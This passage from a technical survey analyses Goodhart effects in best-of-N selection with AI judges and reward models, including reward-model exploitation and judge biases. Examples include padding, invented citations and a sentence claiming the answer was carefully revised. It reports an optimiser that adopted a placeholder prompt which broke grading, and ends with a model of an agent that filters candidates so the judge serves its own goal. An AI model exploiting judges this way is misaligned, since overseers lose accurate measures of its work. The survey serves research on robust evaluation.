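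| The judge's error | Expected quality as selection gets stronger | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, same spread for every candidate | Keeps rising, if quality is also normal | *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality, with quality much lighter-tailed | Returns to the generator's average | *Catastrophic Goodhart* |
| Power-law, independent, but with a thinner tail than quality | Keeps rising | *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* |
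| Normal, with a larger spread on wrong answers | Falls towards zero accuracy | Yano and colleagues |
| Average of zero at every quality level, but heaviest-tailed for the worst candidates | Can fall without limit | *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* |

The last two cases are worse than the others because the error depends on quality. When error is independent of quality, best-of-N does at least as well on average as submitting a single random candidate, because among candidates with the same error, a better one scores higher and is at least as likely to win. So if the gold score at large N falls below its value at N = 1, independent noise can't explain the drop, whatever its tails look like.

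An error that depends on quality can cancel the benefit of selection even without heavy tails. *Catastrophic Goodhart* gives an example in which quality is normally distributed and the judge is exactly right about every candidate more than one standard deviation from the average. Its scores for the mediocre candidates in between include normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, but the highest scores all come from mediocre candidates, so average quality at the top returns to zero. As in the contest between correct and wrong answers, the group with the noisier scores gets the highest ones.

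Dependence between quality and error isn't enough on its own to make a judge fail at extreme scores either. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* examines quality and error that are jointly normal but correlated. Expected quality is then linear in the score, so a judge that is useful on ordinary candidates remains useful on extreme ones. The same paper has an example in which quality falls towards its minimum faster when the error has a lighter tail. The rule that heavier tails are worse is therefore reasonable for independent errors but not for errors in general.

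### Best-of-N compared with KL-regularised training

Many developers train the generator to score well while penalising its KL divergence from the original model, but this penalty is weak when scores are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that some policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence. The policy produces answers with extreme scores slightly more often than the original model does, and its true quality need not improve.

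Best-of-N needs a larger KL divergence from the generator than a trained policy does to make a rare answer common, because it can make any answer at most N times as likely as before. Suppose the generator writes a certain answer once in a million attempts, and the judge scores it absurdly highly. A trained policy can produce that answer 1% of the time with a KL divergence of about 0.08 nats. Best-of-N would need about 10,000 candidates to reach the same 1%, which corresponds to a divergence of 8.2 nats.

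In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how much best-of-N can raise the expected judge score. If the chance of a score beyond t shrinks at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ) for some constant K, the expected gain grows no faster than roughly (ln N)^(1/θ). Normal tails correspond to θ = 2 and heavy tails to θ below 1. Going from 100 candidates to 10,000 doubles ln N, which multiplies the bound by about 1.4 for normal tails and by 4 for θ = ½. Zhang and colleagues conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart under these conditions.

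This is a real but limited advantage over KL-regularised training. The assumption rules out power laws, which cause the worst results for independent errors, and the bound applies to the judge's score, not to true quality. The judge with random glitches satisfies the assumption because its errors never exceed 10 points, but the winner's quality still fell by more than half between 100 and 3,000 candidates. Best-of-N can still select the freak answers, though it takes many candidates to reach them.

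Zhang and colleagues' experiments show why tails affect KL-regularised training and best-of-N differently. To make the tails heavy, they raised a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, keeping each score's sign so that the order stayed the same. Under KL-regularised training on these scores, the gold score first rose and then collapsed. Best-of-N would have chosen the same answers before and after the change, because it uses only the order of the scores.

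### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

*Catastrophic Goodhart* tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. The smaller model's scores on 30,000 strings of random tokens looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. Starling's scores on random tokens were less clear, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

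Because sampling rarely reaches the extremes, the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one they found scored only about 2 points above the average for Llama's texts, and Llama would almost never write it. Using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it doesn't rule out rarer and larger errors.

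These results are fairly reassuring about KL-regularised training, at least for the two models tested. They are much weaker evidence about best-of-N, because a light-tailed score distribution is only indirect evidence about the errors. It is some evidence if the judge's scale matches the scale of true quality. But rescaling can make any set of scores light-tailed without changing the ranking, and best-of-N's failures depend only on the ranking. Testing for those failures requires gold scores for the top-ranked answers.

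### Noise or a broken link?

*When is Goodhart catastrophic*, a blog post on heavy-tailed error, treats the problem as regressional Goodhart, and its technical follow-up is titled *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*. The authors assumed that error is independent of quality because they wanted to study the regressional type and considered the extremal type already formalised by others. This classification is right about the cause, because the errors are pure chance and the judge treats every candidate the same way, as in the normal model.

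The effect of heavy-tailed noise, however, looks like extremal Goodhart, because score tracks quality at ordinary scores but not at very high ones. Manheim and Garrabrant say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between the goal and the proxy to collapse. Normally distributed noise of equal spread doesn't clearly meet that definition, which was the main objection to calling the regressional type Goodhart's law. Since heavy-tailed noise does meet it, the objection holds for the mildest regressional case but not for the whole category.

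Unequal spread is harder to classify. A reward model's scores may vary more on wrong answers because there are more ways to be wrong than to be right, so some wrong answers will score highly by accident. Or the highest-scoring wrong answers may be a kind of text that never appeared in the judge's training, which would make the failure extremal. Both explanations can produce the same means, variances and curve of accuracy against N, so a gold score that rises and then falls doesn't prove extremal Goodhart.

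Reading the winning answers can help to separate the two. Wrong answers that win should look much like other wrong answers if the errors are accidents, but should share features that ordinary answers lack if the text was unfamiliar to the judge. This matters for the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, which *Catastrophic Goodhart* attributes to errors that depend on quality, since independent light-tailed errors shouldn't have caused it. The paper suggests that answers with large errors may trigger features of the reward model that go against what people want. It also leaves open the possibility that the reward models in that experiment had heavy-tailed errors, unlike the open models it tested.

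## Scores outside the judge's experience (extremal Goodhart)

In extremal Goodhart, heavy selection picks answers unlike those the judge learned from. True quality can then fall, even if the judge's scores have almost no noise on ordinary answers.

### An oversimplified judge and a change of regime

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two forms of extremal Goodhart. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the judge has learned a simplified version of the real relationship. This version works on ordinary answers but becomes less accurate the more an answer differs from them.

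Suppose the quality of an explanation depends only on its length, and an explanation of x hundred words has quality x − 0.1x². Quality then peaks at 500 words and drops to zero at 1,000. The judge's training examples were all 100 to 300 words long, and it fitted a straight line to them, 0.33 + 0.6x. At those lengths the line is off by at most 0.07, so a test on ordinary answers would show almost no error. At 800 words the line gives 5.1, but the true quality is 1.6. If a large sample contains an 800-word answer and nothing longer, the judge picks that answer.

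In the second form, a change of regime, the judge has learned the right relationship for ordinary answers, but a different one holds beyond some point. In Manheim and Garrabrant's examples, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, and the relation between height and wind speed changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. A judge that reads only the first 2,000 words of a solution is like the gauge, since it can't detect later mistakes. The counting problem would match the atmosphere example if solutions scoring up to 0.98 got there by clear reasoning, while most of those above 0.98 quoted an invented "official answer key" that the judge accepted as real.

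More examples of ordinary answers would help the judge that fitted a straight line, because enough of them would reveal the slight bend, but they would not help the judge that believes in answer keys.

### A normal distribution with a boundary

*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example in which selection improves both score and quality at first, and then only the score. Score and quality follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation, except that only points inside a large circle around the average can occur. The correlation describes typical points, but the circle has the same radius in every direction, so the point with the highest possible score has only average quality.

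In this example, the correlation is 0.8 and the circle's radius is three standard deviations. The circle removes fewer than 3% of the points and lowers the correlation only to about 0.77, so nobody would notice its effect in an ordinary sample. The table gives averages for the best-of-N winner, in standard deviations of the original distribution.

| Candidates (N) | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's quality without the circle |
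|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Beyond about a hundred candidates, the selected candidate's score rises slowly towards the maximum of 3 while its quality declines. No candidate in the circle that scores 2.9 can have a quality above 0.77. The point with the highest score has a quality of zero, the same as an average candidate.

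Garrabrant uses this example to distinguish extremal from regressional Goodhart, since without the circle only the regressional shortfall remains. Answers with a word limit might behave similarly, because each sentence that only raises the score replaces a sentence of reasoning.

### How Gao and colleagues measured the decline

Gao and colleagues produced the best-known measurements of this kind of fall in 2022. Their gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the judges had between 3 million and 3 billion. For most of the experiments, the generator was a 1.2-billion-parameter model from OpenAI's GPT-3 series. To make training data, the researchers had the generator write pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and they always labeled the gold model's preferred answer as the better one. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing the judges. They scaled the gold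 scores so that the generator's answers had a mean score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The gold score of the best-of-N winner, averaged over many instructions, followed a simple law:

R = d(a − b × d), where d = √KL

The coefficient a is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and b determines how quickly the gains shrink. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different law, in which log d replaces the second d.

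The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new results well. This was a smaller extrapolation than the sixtyfold increase in N suggests, because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 over that range.

Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the judge, and b was smaller for larger judges. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, judges of every size did little better than chance.

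Results for single questions were much less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a judge with 12 million parameters chose "A sponge" from ten candidates, a description of a tornado from 100, and a sentence about potholes from 30,000. The gold model scored the pothole answer at 0.55 and the sponge at 0.48, so its scores were questionable too.

### Where the peak lies

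Written out, the law is R = a × d − b × d². Its slope is a − 2b × d, which is zero at

d = a/(2b)

The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper mislabels a/(2b) as the maximum score.) The score returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak.

Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.2. The peak is then at d = 2.5, which corresponds to 6.25 nats. Setting ln N − (N − 1)/N equal to 6.25 gives N ≈ 1,400, where the gold score is 1.25. But the gold score is 1.18 with only 100 candidates and 1.16 with 60,000, and it wouldn't return to zero until about 200 billion. With these values, a team that goes well past the peak wastes a lot of computation but loses little quality.

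Doubling b from 0.2 to 0.4 halves the height of the peak and moves it from 1,400 candidates to about 12.

### Is the quadratic term extremal Goodhart?

Gao and colleagues interpreted the two terms of their law using Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy. With independent normal noise, the gold score rises in proportion to the judge score, and in these experiments the judge score rose roughly in proportion to d. Noise alone would therefore give a straight line, R = a × d, with a lower slope than the judge score's. Gao and colleagues used the difference between the slopes to measure regressional Goodhart.

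A straight line never turns down, so something else must cause the fall. They expected the cause to be mostly extremal Goodhart, in which selection moves towards answers unlike those in the judge's training data. On this reading, b is smaller for larger judges because they are more robust to unfamiliar answers. They thought their models were too weak to use adversarial strategies.

This is a reasonable inference, but the experiment didn't test it against other causes. The gold score can also fall because the judge's scores vary more on wrong answers than on correct ones, even if none of the answers are unfamiliar to the judge. *Whether or Where?* simulated normally distributed noise with the largest spread on the worst candidates. In the most severe case, quality dropped 1.9 standard deviations from its peak and ended below that of a random pick.

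Two details of Gao and colleagues' experiment support their reading, at least for the oversimplified kind of judge. The preference labels contained no random mistakes, so the judges' errors came from their limited size and data. The judges were also trained on answers from the generator, so the winners at N = 60,000 were rare answers from a source they had seen before. A judge that had learned a rough approximation would be least accurate on such answers, and its errors would plausibly grow smoothly, as the curve did.

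A third detail makes a sudden change of regime less likely. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that judges with equal test losses were equally robust to selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data. Test loss measures accuracy on ordinary comparisons, and that accuracy shouldn't predict much about the extremes if a separate rule applies there.

A more direct test is to vary how familiar the judge's input is while keeping the candidates the same. In *Whether or Where?*, Qwen2.5 7B wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition mathematics problems, and the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored them in several formats. Accuracy showed no statistically supported decline when the reward model received the question and answer in the usual chat format. When it received only the answer, accuracy peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256.

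When the researchers masked the question but kept the chat format, the decline shrank to 0.8 points, which is within the range of chance. The decline therefore seems to have come at least partly from the unusual format, as extremal Goodhart would predict, rather than only from the missing question. The result is narrow, because a second judge, from the Skywork series, showed no decline on answers alone, and neither did Tulu on school mathematics. Removing the question also made Tulu worse at ranking answers in general, so the damage wasn't confined to the highest scores.

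### Declines, and their absence, with newer judges

The largest recent declines in accuracy occurred with small judges. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 answers per problem from Llama 3.2 3B and selected among them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Accuracy on school mathematics peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the judge chose among all 512 answers. Accuracy fell from 11.5% to 8.5% on competition mathematics, and from 17.3% to 1.7% on BIG-Bench Hard, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. Accuracy on school mathematics also declined with two small Skywork judges released in 2025.

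Other judges show no decline over similar ranges. With questions and answers in the normal format, *Whether or Where?* found no supported decline up to N = 256 for any of four reward models on school or competition mathematics. It also analysed a public collection with 32 answers per question, which gave 65 combinations of reward model and task across mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

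Answers in the top eighth by judge score were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations, all involving programming. Only one of the six, with Eurus-RM-7B as the judge, showed a clear rise followed by a fall. Its accuracy peaked at N = 2 and had dropped by 5.9 points at N = 32. With three other judges, accuracy fell as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from. These included Nemotron-340B, by far the largest of them, which lost 7.6 points. These three results don't fit the usual pattern of extremal Goodhart, in which moderate selection helps first.

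These results don't rule out a fall at larger N. A defect confined to the top thousandth of answers has little effect until N approaches 1,000, so it could easily go unnoticed with 32 candidates, or even 256. Yano and colleagues used much larger samples and judges from near the top of a recent leaderboard, and found that accuracy often rose more slowly than with a perfect judge, levelled off or fell.

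The failures in the public collection were fairly easy to predict. *Whether or Where?* used one half of the data to predict where a limit on N would help and the other half to check the predictions. The quality of the top-ranked answers was an excellent predictor, but ordinary ranking accuracy, meaning how often the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one, did about as well. That is encouraging for anyone who can only run ordinary tests, though one simulated judge failed at large N despite a ranking accuracy of 83%.

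### Robots with a faulty simulator

In a paper on best-of-N selection of robot actions, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) put known errors into a judge for a simulated robot, whereas researchers usually have to infer what is wrong with a learned judge. A vision-language-action model, which takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements, proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements at a time. The judge simulated each sequence, scored it for safety and progress, and picked the best. The process repeated after every five control steps.

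The researchers tested three faulty versions of the judge. One added random errors to the predicted positions of objects, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in each direction. In another, the simulated arm responded too weakly to commands, and in the third it responded too strongly. The robot always acted in the correct simulation. The researchers tested 60 cases, including handing over objects near a person's hand, and ran each case ten times in each setting.

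| All 60 cases | Tasks completed safely | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty judges, pooled (N = 75) | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect judge (N = 75) | 49.8% | 4.5% |

Selecting with a faulty judge therefore helped on average. It achieved about half the gain in safe completion, but only about a fifth of the reduction in violations, that a perfect judge achieved.

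Some cases got much worse:

| Case and fault | Candidates (N) | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest human-safety tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Easiest obstacle tasks, arm too responsive | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |
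| Placing a frying pan, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Khattar and colleagues say they chose these cases after seeing the results. The single tasks had only ten runs per setting, so the soda result is a change from five successes to one, and the frying-pan result from one to none. The human-safety result is more solid because it had 18 runs per case, and safe completion fell from 77% to 64%. But the average judge score of the chosen actions in that group also fell between N = 30 and N = 75, so it isn't a clear example of scores rising while quality falls.

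Counting the unsafe actions that the judge had predicted to be safe gives stronger evidence. With noisy positions, the researchers revisited saved decisions and chose the action with the most predicted progress among those the judge predicted to be safe. The number of decisions with an unsafe choice rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. In separate runs with the wrong arm dynamics, these mistakes roughly tripled as N increased. Larger samples contained more unsafe actions that the judge missed, even though the average result improved.

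Only some of this is extremal Goodhart. An arm with the wrong strength is a systematic error, and selection can favour the movements it affects most. The errors in object positions are normally distributed, but the score errors they cause are not. The judge's credit for moving an object towards the goal reaches its maximum at 10 centimetres, the same size as the noise, and there are bonuses for reaching the goal. A small change in a predicted position can therefore change the score a lot. With this noise, safe completion at N = 75 was 44.5%, hardly better than with no selection.

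A learned judge may do worse than these simulators. Khattar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Bakshi and Bose, in which planning with a reward learned from human preferences reduced the true return by up to 76%. In some of those tests, choosing the best of several actions was worse than taking a single one.

### Error that grows with distance from the training data

In extremal Goodhart, the judge's errors should be larger on answers further from its training data, and the distant answers it overrates are the ones it selects from large samples. The cleanest test uses answers drawn without regard to their scores, because selection favours overrated answers at any distance. If the only problem is noise of equal size on every answer, the typical error will be the same at all distances.

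Yu and colleagues measured how unusual an answer is by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of the generator's typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it was trained on, so a larger error means a more unusual answer. Lowering the scores of unusual answers raised accuracy on school mathematics from 71.5% to 81.1% at N = 512.

The type of distance mattered. In a separate comparison, a network trained to predict the reward model's representation gave 81.0% at N = 512, while one trained to predict the output of a random network gave 74.9%. This suggests that the harmful answers were unusual in ways that affected the judge, not just unusual as text.

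One of their examples is a long, wrong solution that the judge ranked near the top of 1,000 candidates. In the problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, which is four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The question is how much Raymond's and David's amounts differ. The solution mistakenly halves David's 100 pounds instead of Sarah's 400 and gets a difference of 50 pounds, when the answer is 100. It also ignores the required answer format. The adjustment for unusualness moved the solution close to the bottom of the ranking.

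This fits extremal Goodhart but doesn't prove it. Choosing the most typical answer, with no judge, gave 80.3% on school mathematics at N = 512. On BIG-Bench Hard it gave 22.1%, twice the 11.0% from combining it with the judge. Typical answers may be more likely to be correct and to follow the required format. The adjustment could then raise accuracy even if the judge's errors were no larger on unusual answers. To identify the cause, a team has to compare judge scores with gold scores at each distance.

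## Features that go with quality without causing it (causal Goodhart)

Causal Goodhart comes from altering candidates to raise their scores. According to the test in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, a system that only chooses among candidates, such as best-of-N, avoids it. But many systems that use a judge also edit their candidates or change how the generator writes them.

### Choosing a long answer and making an answer long

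Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and a crude judge scores answers by length alone. Quality equals informativeness, which is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and length equals informativeness plus independent normal noise with the same variance. On average, the quality of the longest of 100 answers is then 1.77 standard deviations above the generator's mean, as with the noisy judge discussed earlier. If a developer instead tells the generator to pad every answer, the answers get longer but their quality doesn't change.

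Gao and colleagues use the term more loosely, describing causal Goodhart as a generalisation of regressional Goodhart. In their example, informativeness makes answers both longer and better, so a reward model favours length. They argue that selecting on its scores gives longer answers that are no better. Their claim is wrong in the calculation above, because a long answer is more likely to be informative. It is right if all the candidates for a question are equally informative, because length then varies for other reasons and choosing by length is no better than choosing at random.

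Manheim and Garrabrant don't count this case as causal. They write that someone who overlooks a shared cause and selects on the proxy can make regressional or extremal Goodhart worse, but that causal Goodhart requires an intervention. Their definitions therefore support the narrow reading. Causal structure still matters without an intervention. In *On the strength of Goodhart's law*, Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi argue that a model that learns without accounting for causal structure can end up optimising a proxy at odds with the true goal.

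The narrow reading is also more useful, because it identifies a failure that a more accurate judge may not prevent. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a correct model of wind speeds that stops being correct once people use it to build so many windmills that they slow the wind. Similarly, a judge could be right about every unaltered answer and fail as soon as a developer starts altering them.

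### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three interventions by where they act in the causal structure.

A developer can intervene on a shared cause of score and quality. Suppose the developer gives the generator a fact sheet for each question, which makes all the answers equally informative. Quality may well rise, but the remaining differences in length are noise, so the judge can no longer find the better answers. If the fact sheet puts every answer one standard deviation above the old average, the quality of a single answer rises from 0 to 1, while that of the judge's pick from 100 candidates falls from 1.77 to 1. Without the fact sheet, the judge needs about eight candidates to reach a quality of 1.

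In this kind of failure, the judge's score depends on a feature that tends to go with quality, such as the final check in the counting problem. Once the developer requires every solution to include a check, its presence no longer distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

The third possibility is to set the score directly. Suppose a template ends every answer with "Score: 10/10", and the software that reads the judge's report picks up that line instead of the judge's own rating. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar accident that really happened. An optimiser was rewriting the instructions for a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, and it kept whichever version produced ratings closest to a reference set. One version replaced the grading criteria with a placeholder. The judge's replies then contained no ratings, so the software filled in a 3 every time. The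 average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's scattered 4s and 5s, and the optimiser adopted the version with the placeholder.

### When a search starts to edit its candidates

In 2017, Garrabrant couldn't think of a good AI example of causal Goodhart. Examples are now easy to find because several common uses of a judge go beyond choosing among candidate answers.

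Revision shows this most clearly. Suppose a judge gives a solution that ends in 301 a score of 0.6 and comments that it is hard to follow. The generator adds headings and the score rises to 0.8, but the answer is still 301. Clear headings in a fresh solution may have been a sign that the solver had organised the count properly, but the generator added these in response to the comment, so they aren't evidence of that.

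Giving the generator the grading rubric has the same effect on the first draft. If the rubric gives credit for stating assumptions, every answer will state some, whether or not they matter. An item such as "test the method on a small case" is safer because a generator that actually runs the test can discover its mistake. For the integers below 20, the faulty method gives 7, but the true count is 8. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends checking for such a causal link before acting on a proxy.

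Evolutionary search, which repeatedly makes small random changes to the highest-scoring answers and scores the results, is harder to classify. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution in a footnote as a form of selection. But a mutation that adds headings to an otherwise unchanged answer is an intervention on headings, even if it happens at random. Over many rounds, the surviving answers accumulate edits that the search kept only for their effect on the score.

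A prompt optimiser selects the prompt with the best results from many candidates, but each prompt changes the features of every answer written under it. Wahi reports an example from a system that reviewed contracts and gave a rationale for each finding. A judge compared these rationales with those of human reviewers. The optimiser found a prompt that wrapped every rationale in boilerplate full of words the judge favoured. The pass rate for rationales rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change.

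Reviewers who understand a defect probably tend to use its standard name, so using the name was a reasonable sign of understanding until the prompt supplied it to every answer. Wahi's evidence comes from commercial use, with test suites of 9 to 100 cases, so the contrast between the two measures matters more than the exact percentages.

A team can look for this failure by revising a random set of answers and comparing their gold scores before and after. Suppose fresh answers that the judge scores 0.2 higher are correct 15 percentage points more often, but revisions that raise the judge score by 0.2 don't change how many answers are correct. If the revised answers still resemble ordinary ones, the failure is probably causal. If they don't, it could be extremal.

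### Fluency without competence

The following argument is an inference from the definitions, not an experimental result. In text written by people, fluency and correctness shared a cause, the author's competence. Someone who knew enough mathematics to solve a problem usually also knew how to write up the solution, so a judge could treat fluent writing as evidence of a correct answer. Training a language model to write well is an intervention on fluency. The model then writes fluently whether or not it is right, so the link between fluency and correctness is broken before the judge sees any candidates.

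Suppose a judge accepts any fluent answer. If 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones are fluent, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by four. If a new generator writes 99% of both kinds fluently, acceptance doesn't change the odds.

With graded scores, the damage depends on how much fluency still varies among the answers. If all the answers are equally fluent, the credit for fluency raises every score equally. The ranking doesn't change, but the scores are too high, so more wrong answers pass a fixed threshold. If fluency varies independently of correctness, it adds noise to the ranking. By Garrabrant's test, the causal step happened when developers trained the generator, and later selection is subject only to regressional or extremal Goodhart.

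The link between fluency and correctness may be weaker rather than broken, since a model might still write less clearly when it is guessing. A judge trained on the generator's own answers, like those of Gao and colleagues, can also learn how weakly fluency now predicts correctness. But some current judges seem to rely on surface quality, though how often they miss fluent errors has to be measured. Wahi describes a backend service that leaked memory until it crashed under sustained load. The judge gave it 4 out of 5 for robustness and praised the code as idiomatic, while a human expert gave it 1.

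### Experiments that change one feature

Researchers can measure how much a feature affects the score by changing that feature and keeping the answer's content fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this in *One Bias After Another* with five reward models and school mathematics problems. For each problem, they had a correct solution (averaging 171 words), a wrong one of similar length (averaging 184), and a padded version of the correct one (averaging 477). If length didn't matter, a judge would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often with and without the padding.

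All five models showed a length bias, but not in the same direction. An older model from the OpenAssistant project did no better than chance on the unpadded solutions but usually ranked the padded correct solution above the wrong one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the bias toward long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this overcorrected.

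The five models also gave lower scores to answers that expressed doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Among wrong answers, all five preferred those stated directly to those with such a hedge.

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff tested language models that compare two answers (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). The table shows the percentage-point change in how often the models favoured the better answer when a feature was added to it.

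| Feature added to the better answer | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Five judges from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | +9 | −4 | −10 to −19 |
| Invented citation | +6 | −14 | −32 to −39 |
| Emotional tone | −16 | −61 | −55 to −77 |

Every judge had instructions to ignore length, but these evidently weren't enough. Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each possible verdict without writing any text. These models cost about a 37th as much as the 2026 language models, which makes them tempting for judging very large samples. When the better answer had an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%.

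A feature can also affect selection without changing the judge's verdict. For some features, including citations and emotional tone, on 19 to 24% of the prompts the median typed decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 but its verdict stayed the same. In best-of-N, a shift of that size can decide which of several close candidates wins.

These results may overstate the effect of the features themselves. In the padding and tone tests, both answers were correct and the better one was only clearer, so a judge could be right to change its verdict if a rewrite made that answer less clear. Some of the invented citations were implausible, and a judge may be right to distrust them.

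In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), people confirmed that changes of tone and length preserved the answers' quality. An unfavourable change of tone lowered the scores of one judge, Llama 3.1 8B, by only 0.07 points on a 1–10 scale. The comparison is rough, because this judge scored answers one at a time and the rewrites were different.

Some of their other changes left the answer itself untouched. Adding a sentence that claimed the response had been carefully revised raised Llama's scores by about 0.8 points, averaged over nine sets of questions. This is an almost pure case of causal Goodhart, since the claim didn't change the answer. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the scores by 1.56 points, but a note that most had found it helpful also lowered them, by about 0.5.

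Xu and colleagues found the same asymmetry across seven judges. Unfavourable features lowered scores by 0.36 to 0.94 points on average, while favourable ones raised them by at most 0.24, and two kinds of favourable feature lowered them. Adding favourable features indiscriminately would therefore gain little with these judges, but a search that tries many edits could find the few that raise the score.

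In all rewriting experiments, a language model asked to change one feature often changes others too, for instance by tidying the formatting. *RATE* (2024) reduces this problem by rewriting twice. To measure how length affects a long answer's score, it shortens the answer, lengthens the result again, and compares the two rewrites' scores. Both come from the same rewriter, so its incidental changes should cancel out on average.

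### Judges trained to ignore a feature

Causal reward modelling tries to make a judge's score depend only on features that cause quality. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on pairs of answers that differ mainly in one such feature. It also attaches pairs of answers to unrelated questions and labels each pair a tie, because neither answer is useful. This trains the model not to reward bullet points when the content is irrelevant.

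Other methods correct the scores of an existing model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a possibly nonlinear curve to the relation between length and score, and reports improvements in best-of-N. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) corrects for paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold text as well as length.

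Fein and colleagues make the correction inside the model. They take the reward model's internal representations of padded and unpadded answers, average each group, and scale the difference between the averages to a vector p of length 1. For a new answer with representation h, they then remove the part that lies along p:

corrected h = h − (p · h) p

In best-of-64 on new school mathematics problems, the average size of the correlation between length and score within a problem fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Length bias therefore did little harm when the system only chose among answers, although padding clearly affected the same judges. One likely reason is that a generator's answers to the same problem don't differ much in length. Someone who edits answers can make them any length, so a bias that barely lowers best-of-N accuracy could still be easy to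 exploit.

The method didn't work for every feature. When Fein and colleagues tried to stop the models from favouring answers that agree with the user, the models also became less likely to favour such answers when the user was right.

Removing one bias can also push optimisation towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B against a Skywork reward model plus a length penalty. The answers became shorter but expressed more confidence. Accuracy fell on TriviaQA's open-ended questions but didn't change on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The same Skywork model was among the five that gave lower scores to hedged answers, which may explain why confidence increased.

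Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or overcorrects it. This applies even to tests designed to expose style bias. One such test, in *BiasReducer* (2026), uses pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer and the other is at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias. They recommend testing a corrected judge on the answers that best-of-N or training produces with it, and tracking length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

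## Candidates from an agent with its own goals (adversarial Goodhart)

In adversarial Goodhart, the agent supplying the candidates wants something other than good answers and uses its knowledge of how the judge scores to choose what the judge sees. This differs from the case of a developer who edits candidates to raise their scores but still wants them to be good.

### Filtering candidates before the judge sees them

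Manheim and Garrabrant model this as two rounds of selection. The agent selects first, knowing that the user will select afterwards by judge score:

judge score = quality + X

agent's criterion = agent's goal × X

X is anything besides quality that affects the score, such as a confident tone. The agent forwards only the candidates that do well by its own criterion. Manheim and Garrabrant connect the model with Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's observation that the more people rely on an indicator for decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it.

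Suppose X and the agent's goal are each +1 or −1, at random and independently. A judge that favours X = +1 then serves the agent half the time. If the agent keeps only the candidates for which the product of the two is +1, the two values always match. The judge still favours X = +1, but now every candidate it picks serves the agent.

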